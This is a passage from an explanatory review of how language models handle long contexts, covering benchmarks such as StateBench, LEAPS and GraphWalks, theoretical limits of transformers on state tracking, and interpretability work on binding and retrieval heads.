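| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Neither distraction nor dilution can explain these losses, because masked tokens receive no attention. That leaves the distance of 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question as a possible cause. To test this, Du and colleagues moved the blank space before the evidence, so the evidence sat right next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

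Du and colleagues conclude that length alone reduces performance, but each of their controls leaves another explanation open. Masking the extra tokens stops them from diluting attention but keeps the distance between the evidence and the question. Putting blank space before the evidence removes that distance, but the blank tokens still take some of the attention. Both models use RoPE, in which only relative positions matter, so masking 30,000 tokens before the evidence would remove both effects and should change very little. Distance and dilution together might therefore account for everything that the paper attributes to length.

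The closed models generally lost less accuracy when 30,000 blank tokens were added. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the variables perfectly, and in mathematics GPT-4o lost 7 points while Gemini gained 6. But a Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model may have declined to answer or used the wrong format rather than reasoned badly.

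As a remedy, Du and colleagues had models recite the evidence and then work from the recitation alone. This helped Mistral in mathematics and raised GPT-4o's score on one set of questions in the RULER benchmark from 68.4% to 72.4% with 32,000-token inputs. GPT-4o also gained 2 points with 4,000-token inputs, so reciting may help in itself and not only by shortening the context. The method can't help if the model fails to recite the right evidence.

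### Questions that share no words with the evidence

Models have more trouble finding evidence when it doesn't resemble the question. In NoLiMa, a test that Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model might have to identify which character has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on NoLiMa than when the question and evidence share words. They also point out that 72.4% of its items require outside knowledge of this kind, so most items test that knowledge as well as the ability to find evidence without shared words.

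Their own experiment varied only how close in meaning the sentence with the answer was to the question. They wrote eight versions of that sentence and placed them in essays or research papers of increasing length. The better models could answer from all the versions in short texts. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for the versions that were less similar to the question.

Attention dilution would produce this pattern if similar wording creates a larger score gap. Among 1,000 tokens, reducing the gap from 10 to 7 still leaves the token with 52% of the weight, but among 100,000 it leaves only 1%. Hong and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so this is only a possible explanation. In the lease example, the amendment mentions neither tenants nor notice, so dilution would put it at a greater disadvantage in a 120-page file than in a 5-page one.

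They also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, including those that wrote reasoning text first. Claude models had the largest gaps, mainly because they tended to say that they couldn't answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, and it wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates.

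In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, models had to copy a list that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. The models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning, especially in long lists. Chroma, the company where Hong and colleagues did this work, makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable. However, it has published the code for the experiments.

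### Irrelevant text that changes the answer

Other text in the context can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the wrong answers from their five older models matched the correct answer to another problem in the context. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% did, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because many of the answers are small whole numbers, but coincidences should be about equally common in both positions. When the target problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, 98% of the mistakes by Qwen 2.5-7B and MiMo-v2-Flash matched another problem's answer. Only 55% of GLM-4.7-FlashX's mistakes did, so that model must often have failed in some other way.

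Hong and colleagues added misleading sentences to the text. They asked models for the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week. The misleading sentences included advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, and advice the writer no longer believed in. One such sentence reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models more often said they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

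The surrounding text affected performance even when it contained no competing answer. All 18 models did better on average when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays, although one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. The researchers have no explanation for this.

Clause 14 of the lease is the hardest kind of misleading passage, because it closely matches the question and nothing in it shows that the number it gives is out of date.

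## Can models combine evidence spread across the whole context?

Most of the tests described so far have one relevant passage, so a model can get a perfect score while ignoring 99% of its context. Success shows that it can find a passage but not that it can combine several. Other tests require the model to combine many passages. Here is a tiny version of each kind, with a one-fact question for comparison. A real test would put thousands of other sentences between these.

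| Task | Context | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The deposit for unit 2 is £900. | What is the deposit for unit 2? | £900 |
| Several facts | Unit 1 pays £500. Unit 2 pays £700. Unit 3 pays £600. | Which units pay more than £550? | Units 2 and 3 |
| Chain of facts | Mr Okafor rents unit 2. Ms Lind is Mr Okafor's guarantor. | Who guarantees the rent for unit 2? | Ms Lind |
| Counting | Letter 1: The heating has failed. Letter 2: Thanks for the repair. Letter 3: The lift is stuck. | How many letters are complaints? | Two |
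| Tracking changes | The red key is in box A. Swap the contents of A and B. Swap the contents of B and C. | Where is the red key? | Box C |
| Learning a pattern | Dana won with rock and played rock again. Dana lost with paper and switched to scissors. Dana won with paper and played paper again. | Dana has just won with scissors. What comes next? | Probably scissors |

A chain of facts is harder to search than a set of separate facts. Mr Okafor's name isn't in the question, so the model has to find the first sentence before it can look for the second. To count, the model has to judge every letter. To track changes, it needs every swap in the right order, since doing the second swap first would leave the red key in box B. In the last task, no single game settles the answer, and all the games together only make it probable.

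### Several facts and chains of facts

OpenAI's GraphWalks test fills the context with a long list of links between nodes whose names are random strings. Suppose the list contains a → b, a → c, b → d and c → e. A *parents* question might ask which nodes link to d, and the answer is b. A *breadth-first* question might ask which nodes are exactly two steps from a, and the answer is d and e. Anthropic (2026) gives these scores in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards.

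| Question type and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first, 1 million | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

The scores are F1, which combines the share of the nodes the model named that are correct with the share of the correct nodes that it named. If the correct nodes are d and e and the model names only d, these shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. A score of 79.4 therefore doesn't mean that 79.4% of the answers were completely correct.

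In a parents question, every link the model needs contains the name in the question. A breadth-first question requires a new search for each node found, and if the model misses one node, it may miss every node beyond it. This probably explains why Mythos 5 does so much worse on breadth-first questions at a million tokens. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less reliable, because Anthropic reworded an ambiguous instruction and corrected the scoring for its own models but took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI.

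The companies' later publications contain less about this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only one test under long context, ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead reports results on MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on conversations of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are very good results, but the answer to each question is in one place.

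*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on all of these skills. Its recall score averages four tests of finding stated facts, and its version of MRCR has four similar requests instead of eight. Each cell gives the score at 8,000 tokens, then at 128,000.

| Model | Recall | GraphWalks | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 → 99.1 | 75.1 → 42.7 | 91.1 → 62.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.7 → 94.5 | 42.9 → 33.2 | 73.3 → 29.9 |
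| Kimi Linear | 99.2 → 98.4 | 68.5 → 55.1 | 94.3 → 81.5 |

Gemma 4 31B could still find almost any stated fact at 128,000 tokens, but its GraphWalks score was more than 30 points lower than at the shorter length. Qwen3.5-35B, which writes reasoning text, showed no such decline, scoring 78.3 on GraphWalks at both lengths.

### Counting and summarising

Oolong, a test that Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues released in November 2025, consists of questions that require a model to classify each item in a collection and then add up the results. One half uses collections of short texts and includes questions such as which category is the most common. The other half uses transcripts of role-playing games. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on both halves at a context length of 128,000 tokens. All three models have since had successors, so these scores are a 2025 baseline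 and may not apply to current models.

Even a model that reads every item can get the total wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 letters are complaints and the model classifies each letter correctly 95% of the time. It will count about 285 of the 300 complaints and mistakenly add about 35 of the other 700 letters, or 320 in total. These errors would hardly matter if the user asked whether most of the letters were complaints, but they would make an exact count almost impossible. Models can also lose track of items while counting, as they did in Shan and colleagues' experiments when they had to answer immediately.

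### Four levels of tracking changes

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts change-tracking tasks into four levels by how a variable gets its value. The lease could contain examples of all four.

| Level | Technical name | Example in code | Example in the lease | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R-trivial | `let x = 4` | "The deposit is £900," never amended | The one value |
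| 2 | Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | "The period becomes thirty days." | The latest value |
| 3 | Soluble | `x = x + 3` | "The rent rises by £50." | The last fixed value and every later change |
| 4 | General finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | "Units 3 and 4 exchange parking spaces." | Every exchange, in order |

The first two levels only require finding the right assignment, while the other two require combining many assignments. In StateBench, the benchmark that comes with the paper, the median share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result was 8% for problems on the first two levels, 76% on level 3 and 75% on level 4. A model that skips a few random steps will therefore often still answer correctly on level 2 but hardly ever on level 4.

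The levels come from algebra. Any two updates in a row amount to a single combined update, and a finite set of updates that is closed under such combination, and includes one that changes nothing, is a *finite monoid*. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite monoid can be built from a few kinds of simple parts. Level 1 needs only switches that can be set once. Level 2 adds registers that can be overwritten, and level 3 adds counters that start again from zero after reaching a prime number. Level 4 also allows groups of rearrangements that no combination of these parts can produce. (Strictly speaking, swaps go beyond level 3 only when there are at least five variables.)

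### What transformers can do in theory

For the first three levels, the paper describes how attention could do the job.

- On level 1, a head checks whether a certain assignment appears anywhere.
- On level 2, a head gives higher scores to later assignments, so that it attends to the most recent one.
- On level 3, heads count how often each increase occurs, and the next layers multiply, add and take the remainder. If a counter restarts at 5 and the text contains seven increases of 1 and four of 3, the total is 7 + 12 = 19, and the remainder is 4.

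Counting works on level 3 because increases give the same total in any order. The result of a series of swaps depends on their order, so knowing how often each swap occurred isn't enough to work it out.

Which problems a transformer can solve also depends on how precisely it calculates. In the theory, a transformer solves a problem if a single network, with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers, gives the right answer for inputs of every length. If every calculation uses a fixed number of bits, an ordinary transformer can solve all the problems on level 1 and no others, although some ways of rounding let it solve part of level 2. If only the sums inside attention are more precise, it can solve some of level 2 but not all.

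The paper also considers an idealised transformer whose heads attend only to the highest-scoring tokens and whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It proves that this transformer can solve everything up to level 3 but nothing beyond it, assuming that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Under the same assumption, a transformer with ordinary attention and the same precision can't go beyond level 3 either, but it isn't known whether it can solve all of level 3.

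A transformer with enough layers can still follow a short sequence, such as a few swaps, on any level. The limits apply only as the sequence gets longer while the number of layers stays fixed.

Recurrent layers have different limits. Gated DeltaNet, a layer of this kind, stores information in a matrix S and updates it with each token:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The key *k*, a vector of length 1, selects a slot in the matrix, and *v* is the new value. α controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, and β controls how strongly it overwrites the slot. If both are 1, the layer replaces the old value in the slot with *v*, as level 2 requires. If β can go up to 2, the layer can also swap the contents of two slots. For instance, if k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix I − βkkᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so multiplying by it exchanges the first two slots. A network of these layers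 can in theory solve all four levels.

When β can't exceed 1, the layers can still solve all problems on level 2, and rounding errors let them solve some on level 3. One example in the paper rounds to two decimal places, so the same update turns (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16) and back. A network could use this alternation to track whether it has processed an odd or even number of tokens.

### Results on StateBench

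StateBench problems have up to 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 assignments. The four levels come from the same source problems, so the number of variables and the positions of the assignments match across levels. Each problem also appears in six forms, including computer code, instructions for spreadsheet cells and descriptions of people moving between rooms.

The first experiments used small models, with 275 million parameters, trained on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. The transformers learned levels 1 and 2 at those lengths. Versions with RoPE still worked on problems about ten times as long, while versions without position encoding got worse on anything longer than the training problems. On level 4, the transformers didn't fully learn even the training lengths. Models with Gated DeltaNet layers solved the first three levels at all lengths up to 64,000 assignments. On level 4,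 they learned the training lengths perfectly, and those with β up to 2 still worked up to about ten times that length.

Ordinary training on text didn't produce the same ability. Two Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, one a hybrid with recurrent layers, did well on level 1 and got about 90% on level 2, with lower scores on longer inputs. On level 4, they did no better than guessing at any length. These are the best results across the six ways of writing the problems, and the wording made a large difference. The models were much better at tracking "special magic numbers" hidden in an essay, as in the RULER benchmark, than at tracking spreadsheet cells through the same changes.

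The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final state rather than choose among five options. All four did well on levels 1 and 2. On levels 3 and 4, they fell to chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, with scores near zero on the hardest problems. The amendment to the lease is a level 2 change, so these models should handle it if they find it. A file with hundreds of rent adjustments and exchanged parking spaces would be much harder.

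Most of a real lease is less demanding than that, but computer programs often aren't. When the researchers measured real Python functions from the CruxEval test, many had very low sensitivity and many others had very high. They take this as evidence that understanding ordinary code can require the harder kinds of tracking.

### State tracking in LEAPS

LEAPS has six datasets for state tracking and six for learning patterns. Some are games with cups or coins, and others use real data, such as changes to software projects and the moves of top chess players. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models. To combine datasets with different scales, they converted each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average across all models and context lengths. The last row shows simple strategies that barely use the context, such as guessing at random or assuming that nothing has changed.

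| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 | Patterns, 8,000 tokens | Patterns, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

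The models were almost equally good at state tracking in short contexts, but all of them got worse in long ones, some much more than others. At 512,000 tokens, the same five models still had nearly perfect recall, but they often did no better than the simple strategies on the games with cups and coins and on a simulated market. Neither Yen and colleagues nor StateBench tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so stronger models may well do better.

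A variation on the coin game agrees with the StateBench hierarchy. In the standard version, 90% of the steps add or remove one coin, and 10% swap two piles. When Yen and colleagues reversed these proportions, scores on short inputs fell by as much as half. At 128,000 tokens, both versions scored about 60%, which was worse than answering that every pile still had its original number of coins. (A score of 60% here means an average error of 40 coins on a scale of 0 to 100.)

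In the market simulation, the researchers also listed the orders from last to first. This should be much harder for a system that updates its picture of the market after each order, yet most scores changed by less than three points. This suggests that the models weren't processing the orders one by one, although models that do badly in both versions can't show much difference.

### Learning a pattern from many examples

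With a long context window, a user can put hundreds or thousands of worked examples into the prompt instead of training the model on them. This is called *many-shot* or *many-example* prompting. For instance, a bank might list customers' messages, each with the department that should handle it, then ask the model which department should handle a new one.

Accuracy often rises with the number of examples, but this doesn't show that the model has learned a rule from all of them. If the new message is "Where is my new card?", the model might just find an earlier message such as "My card hasn't arrived" and copy its label. More examples would still help, because they make a close match more likely.

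Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024). On classification tasks with many possible labels, accuracy kept rising up to thousands of examples. The researchers then let each example attend only to others in its own small block, while the new item could still attend to all of them. This made little difference, though it should have lowered accuracy substantially if the model had been building up an understanding of the task from one example to the next. The model also did very well with a short prompt containing only the examples most similar to the new item, though this advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. The researchers concluded that the gains don't come from encoding many examples together. Looking back at relevant examples would explain both results, but the final position can also combine information from many examples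 at once, and the block experiment doesn't rule that out.

Copying from a similar example works less well on the LEAPS datasets, which each require the model to work out something specific to one context. In one dataset, the head of a conference committee ranks papers by a weighted sum of their scores for novelty, significance, soundness, presentation and reproducibility. The model gets earlier rankings but not the weights.

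An example with two qualities shows how such evidence combines. Suppose a paper that scores 5 for novelty and 2 for soundness ranks above one that scores 3 and 4. Novelty must then have a larger weight than soundness. If a paper with 4 and 1 ranks below one with 3 and 4, the weight of novelty must be less than three times that of soundness. Each comparison slightly narrows the possible range for the ratio of the two weights. With five qualities, the model must estimate four such ratios, so predicting a new ranking usually requires many earlier ones.

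Longer inputs should improve performance on these tasks. If a player's habits are fixed, 16 times as many rounds of rock, paper, scissors should reduce the random error in an estimate of those habits to a quarter. But only GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 1.51 to 1.60 up to 64,000 tokens, then fell to 1.17. Each dataset had only 50 questions for these models, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, a score that stays level while the evidence grows sixteenfold suggests that the model isn't using most of the new evidence.

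Reasoning text doesn't always help, because a model can settle on a rule too early. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B had to predict a market movement from a list of numbers. Its reasoning text shows that it noticed the answer in the first example was the last number in the list and confirmed that this was also true of the second. It then applied the rule to the new case without checking the remaining examples, and its answer was wrong.

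### One forward pass, reasoning text and code

The theoretical limits above apply to a single forward pass, so a model can in principle avoid them by writing out its reasoning. It can turn even level 4 into a series of easy steps by writing down the positions of all the keys after each swap, because each step then requires only the last line it wrote and the next instruction.

In practice, small error rates still add up over many steps, as they do when a model counts items by listing them. Even a model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of getting all 64,000 steps of the longest StateBench problems right.

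A model can also run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. Yen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and a Qwen model that was listing the swaps in the cup game reached number 817 before it had to stop. Raising the limit is apparently not enough, since an increase from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens helped on some tasks but a further increase to 32,000 didn't help. The reasoning versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron 3 did worse than the base models they came from, which answered directly. Some of these failures occurred simply because the input and the reasoning together could exceed a model's context window.

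A model could skip most of the work in the cup game, because the game has 100 tables and the question is about only one. If each swap takes about 15 tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens contains about 8,500 swaps, of which roughly 85 concern the right table. A model could copy out those 85 and follow them well within its budget. The failure is therefore partly one of planning and doesn't show that the model couldn't have tracked the cups.

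Code can help even more, because a short program can solve every StateBench problem exactly. Yen and colleagues told models not to use code because they wanted to know what models can do when the material is too unstructured for a program. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* doesn't say whether the leading models could run code or how much reasoning they could write, so we can't tell which of these limits caused their low scores on levels 3 and 4. A user whose assistant can run programs should expect much better results on ledgers, logs and tables. But to count complaints or apply amendments, the model first has to read each passage and convert it into data a program can use, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

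Tools help models with professional tasks but don't remove the difficulty. GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, has 100 tasks on documents such as dosage tables, contracts with nested exhibits and quarterly accounts. In Anthropic's runs, Claude Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the graders' criteria without tools and 87.6% with Python and a tool for cropping images. Part of that gain probably comes from seeing the pages better rather than combining their contents better.

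The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, gives a model a client's emails, spreadsheets and other documents, along with a short request for work. Graders check each result against a list of criteria, with a median of 56 per task. In June 2026, Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion in only 16.9% of the tasks, even though it could run commands and Python. If failures were independent, the model would have a 0.9% chance of meeting all the criteria in a task with 56, so the failures must cluster in certain tasks. The criteria also cover more than the use of evidence. Still, a memo on the lease that got everything right except the amendment on page 97 could meet nearly all the criteria and give the client the wrong notice period.

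## Do models keep a running picture of what they read or look it up when asked?

Suppose twenty letters in the lease file reassign parking spaces among the shops, and the user asks which space unit 3 has now. A model could have kept a record of all the spaces and updated it with each letter, so the record was complete before the model read the question. Or it could have encoded each letter more or less separately and combined the ones about unit 3 only after reading the question.

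These hypotheses predict different activations. Because of the causal mask, activations before the question can't depend on it, so a running record would have to cover every unit the user might ask about. If the model keeps such a record, a probe should be able to read all the assignments from the activations at the end of the last letter. If the model looks up the answer instead, that probe should fail, and a probe for unit 3 alone should succeed once the model has processed the question.

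A transformer may be unable to keep such a record for long, because in each layer a position can use only what earlier positions computed in the layers below. A record that is updated at each letter therefore moves up at least one layer per update, so a network with 40 layers can make at most 40 updates this way. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers can be unreliable even at tracking that requires only finite memory and involves no randomness.

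### Seven boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both hypotheses on short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, then describes operations that add, remove or move objects. In one example, someone puts a watch into box 1, removes the jar from box 2, and moves the apple from box 0 to box 1.

| Box | At the start | After the three operations |
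|---|---|---|
| 0 | Apple | Nothing |
| 1 | Peach | Peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | Clock, jar | Clock |
| 3 to 6 | One object each | No change |

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model must continue it. The researchers studied three open models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. For CodeLlama and Llama, they trained three sets of 100 probes on the vector at the final "the". Each set had one probe for each object that could appear.

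- *Global* probes predict which box the object is in, if any.
- *Local* probes predict whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- *Mention* probes predict whether the text mentions the object at all.

Each text leaves out most of the 100 objects, so a probe could score well by always predicting that an object is absent. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on only the mentioned objects. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer (guessing would score about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (guessing would score about 0.5). The mention probes also did well. The vector thus contained a lot of information about which objects had appeared and which were in box 1, but little about where the others were. Llama showed the same pattern.

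The probes did no better at the full stop after the last operation, before the question began. This suggests that their poor results at the final "the" weren't just due to the model having already discarded the other boxes. Probes also couldn't read the updated contents of the affected boxes from the operations themselves.

A more serious problem is that the models were bad at the task. With the prompt from the probing experiments, CodeLlama listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes only 2% to 29% of the time, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Llama scored 26% to 56% with empty boxes included. With two worked examples in the prompt, it reached 57% to 91%, but the probes weren't trained on that version. The models may lack a running picture only because they fail at the task, so these results don't rule one out in models that do it well.

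The probes might also have missed information that was present. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) wrote sets of ten arithmetic questions that differed in only one digit, which isolates that digit's effect on later activations. At the last token of the prompt, a probe that used these comparisons identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the four models. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time, and no more than 52% even after training on 45,000 questions. But those questions varied in wording. When prompts differed only in their numbers, an ordinary probe read the numbers almost perfectly. The box texts all follow one template, so the information in them was probably easier for probes to detect.

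### Gathering the evidence at the end

The models seem to gather the relevant statements in parallel at the last token. A model without a running picture could instead work through the operations in order after the question, one layer after another. The contents of box 1 before the last operation should then become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

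For objects that someone puts into a box, the researchers traced this process through four groups of attention heads.

1. In early layers, heads at the box number in each statement take in the rest of the statement.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question attend to the earlier mention of that number and take in the object's position.
3. Other heads in the middle layers pass that position to the last token.
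4. In later layers, heads at the last token attend to the object itself and make its name more likely.

So the model first retrieves where the object is in the text, and then what it is.

Shalev Merin found a similar reliance on the original text in two-step arithmetic, such as "b = 3 + 2, a = 4 + b". If a model computes b and carries the result forward, then copying activations from a problem with a different b should change its answer accordingly. Replacing the activations at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, in every layer, had this effect in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Replacing those at one of the original numbers did so in 88% to 90%. The model apparently went back to the numbers when it had to answer. (In another comparison, the replacement at the five positions produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, so the model may carry forward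 a weak version of the final answer.)

### An object removed from every box

Removing an object is harder to explain than adding one, because the correct answer leaves the object out. Tang and colleagues found that the models attach a kind of mark to the removed object. After a sentence about removing the jar from box 2, a probe could read that the jar was gone from box 2 at both the "jar" and "2" tokens. When the researchers erased the information the probe had used, erasing it at "jar" in the early layers brought the jar back into CodeLlama's answer, but erasing it at "2" made no difference.

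The mark that affects the answer is therefore tied to the object, and it makes the model less likely to name the jar for any box. This causes no errors in the original test, because there is only one of each object, so an object that leaves its box is no longer in any box. But it should cause errors in other texts, and the researchers wrote 300 texts of each of three kinds to test this.

- The hat is in box 3. The text says to remove the hat from box 0, where there isn't one, and asks about box 3.
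- Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text says to remove the pill from box 0 and asks about box 3.
- The text says to remove the peach from box 1 and put it in box 0, then asks about box 0.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model wrongly left the object out, and the percentage of those errors that went away when the researchers erased the mark.

| Text | CodeLlama: errors | Repaired | Llama: errors | Repaired |
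|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Pill | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
| Peach | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

Erasing the mark helps less with the peach, perhaps because the model also has to determine that the second operation came after the first. Llama almost never made this error, so its 50% is based on only about three texts.

These errors are better evidence for the look-up account than the probes are, because the researchers predicted them from the mechanism before finding them. A running record of each box would not explain why the model omitted the hat. If a similar mechanism operates on longer documents, a letter saying that unit 3 gives up its storage room might lead a model to omit unit 4's storage room.

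### Matching an object to its owner

To look up unit 4's storage room, a model has to know which room belongs to which unit. Researchers call this *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a *binding ID*, a vector that works like a label, to the vectors of each person and country:

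vector at "France" ≈ vector for France + label 1

vector at "Thailand" ≈ vector for Thailand + label 2

Alice gets label 1 and Bob gets label 2. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose label matches hers.

If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the answers. The researchers estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts, then added it to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". Before the swap, a 30-billion-parameter Llama model was at least 99% accurate. Afterwards it gave each person the other's city, and its accuracy fell to 0% for the first person and 3% for the second. When the researchers also swapped the people's labels, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

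A context with only two people and two countries is an easy case. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". It studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found evidence of three ways they look up an answer.

| Mechanism | What the model uses to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the matching pair in the list, such as fourth |
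| Lexical | The word in the question, such as "Tim" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer itself |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because of the causal mask, which prevents a token's vector from containing information about later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can search for a vector that contains "Tim" and find "tea". For "Who loves tea?", searching for "tea" won't lead to the vector at "Tim", so the model has to get a pointer to Tim from a later token and follow it.

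To separate the mechanisms, the researchers chose lists for which each mechanism would lead to a different answer, then copied the vector at the last token from a run on one list into a run on another. With 20 pairs in a list, the positional mechanism largely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of its answers in the middle. There, the positional signal was spread over neighbouring pairs, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula that combined all three mechanisms reproduced the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

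This may partly explain why some models do worse with evidence in the middle of a long text. In a rent schedule for 20 shops, a model that relied too much on position could report the rent of unit 9 or 11 for unit 10, even though it had attended to roughly the right part of the page.

### Heads that copy from distant text

Once a model has located an answer, it still has to get the words into its output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified attention heads that do this and named them *retrieval heads*, in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked models to repeat the information. A head counts as copying a token if its strongest attention falls on that token in the hidden sentence just as the model writes the same token. Its score is

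retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies / tokens in the hidden sentence.

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called any head that averaged above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified. After further training on longer texts or on conversations, mostly the same heads still qualified.

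When the researchers then masked (disabled) the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on finding the hidden sentence. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. In one test, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, the answer was still fluent but recommended something else, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When models made up an answer without any masking, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the attention sink.

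Masking retrieval heads also lowered Mistral-7B's scores by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, masking them made little difference when the model answered immediately but greatly lowered its scores when it wrote reasoning text first. Writing out reasoning therefore still depends on retrieval, because the model has to keep going back to the question and to its own earlier steps.

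The scoring method favours heads that copy word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it may miss heads that find relevant text by meaning, and that heads chosen this way don't carry over well to other subjects. Finding the amendment on page 97 and relating it to clause 14 may depend on heads that this method would miss.

### Summaries that are present at every token

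Other experiments have found something much closer to a running picture. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can still assign a probability to each state. These probabilities make up a *belief state*, and each new token *x* changes it according to

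new belief = old belief × T(x), rescaled to add up to 1

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process emits *x* and moves to state *j* if it is in state *i*.

For example, one process repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which step comes next, but seeing two tokens can be enough to tell.

| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit |
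|---|---|---|---|
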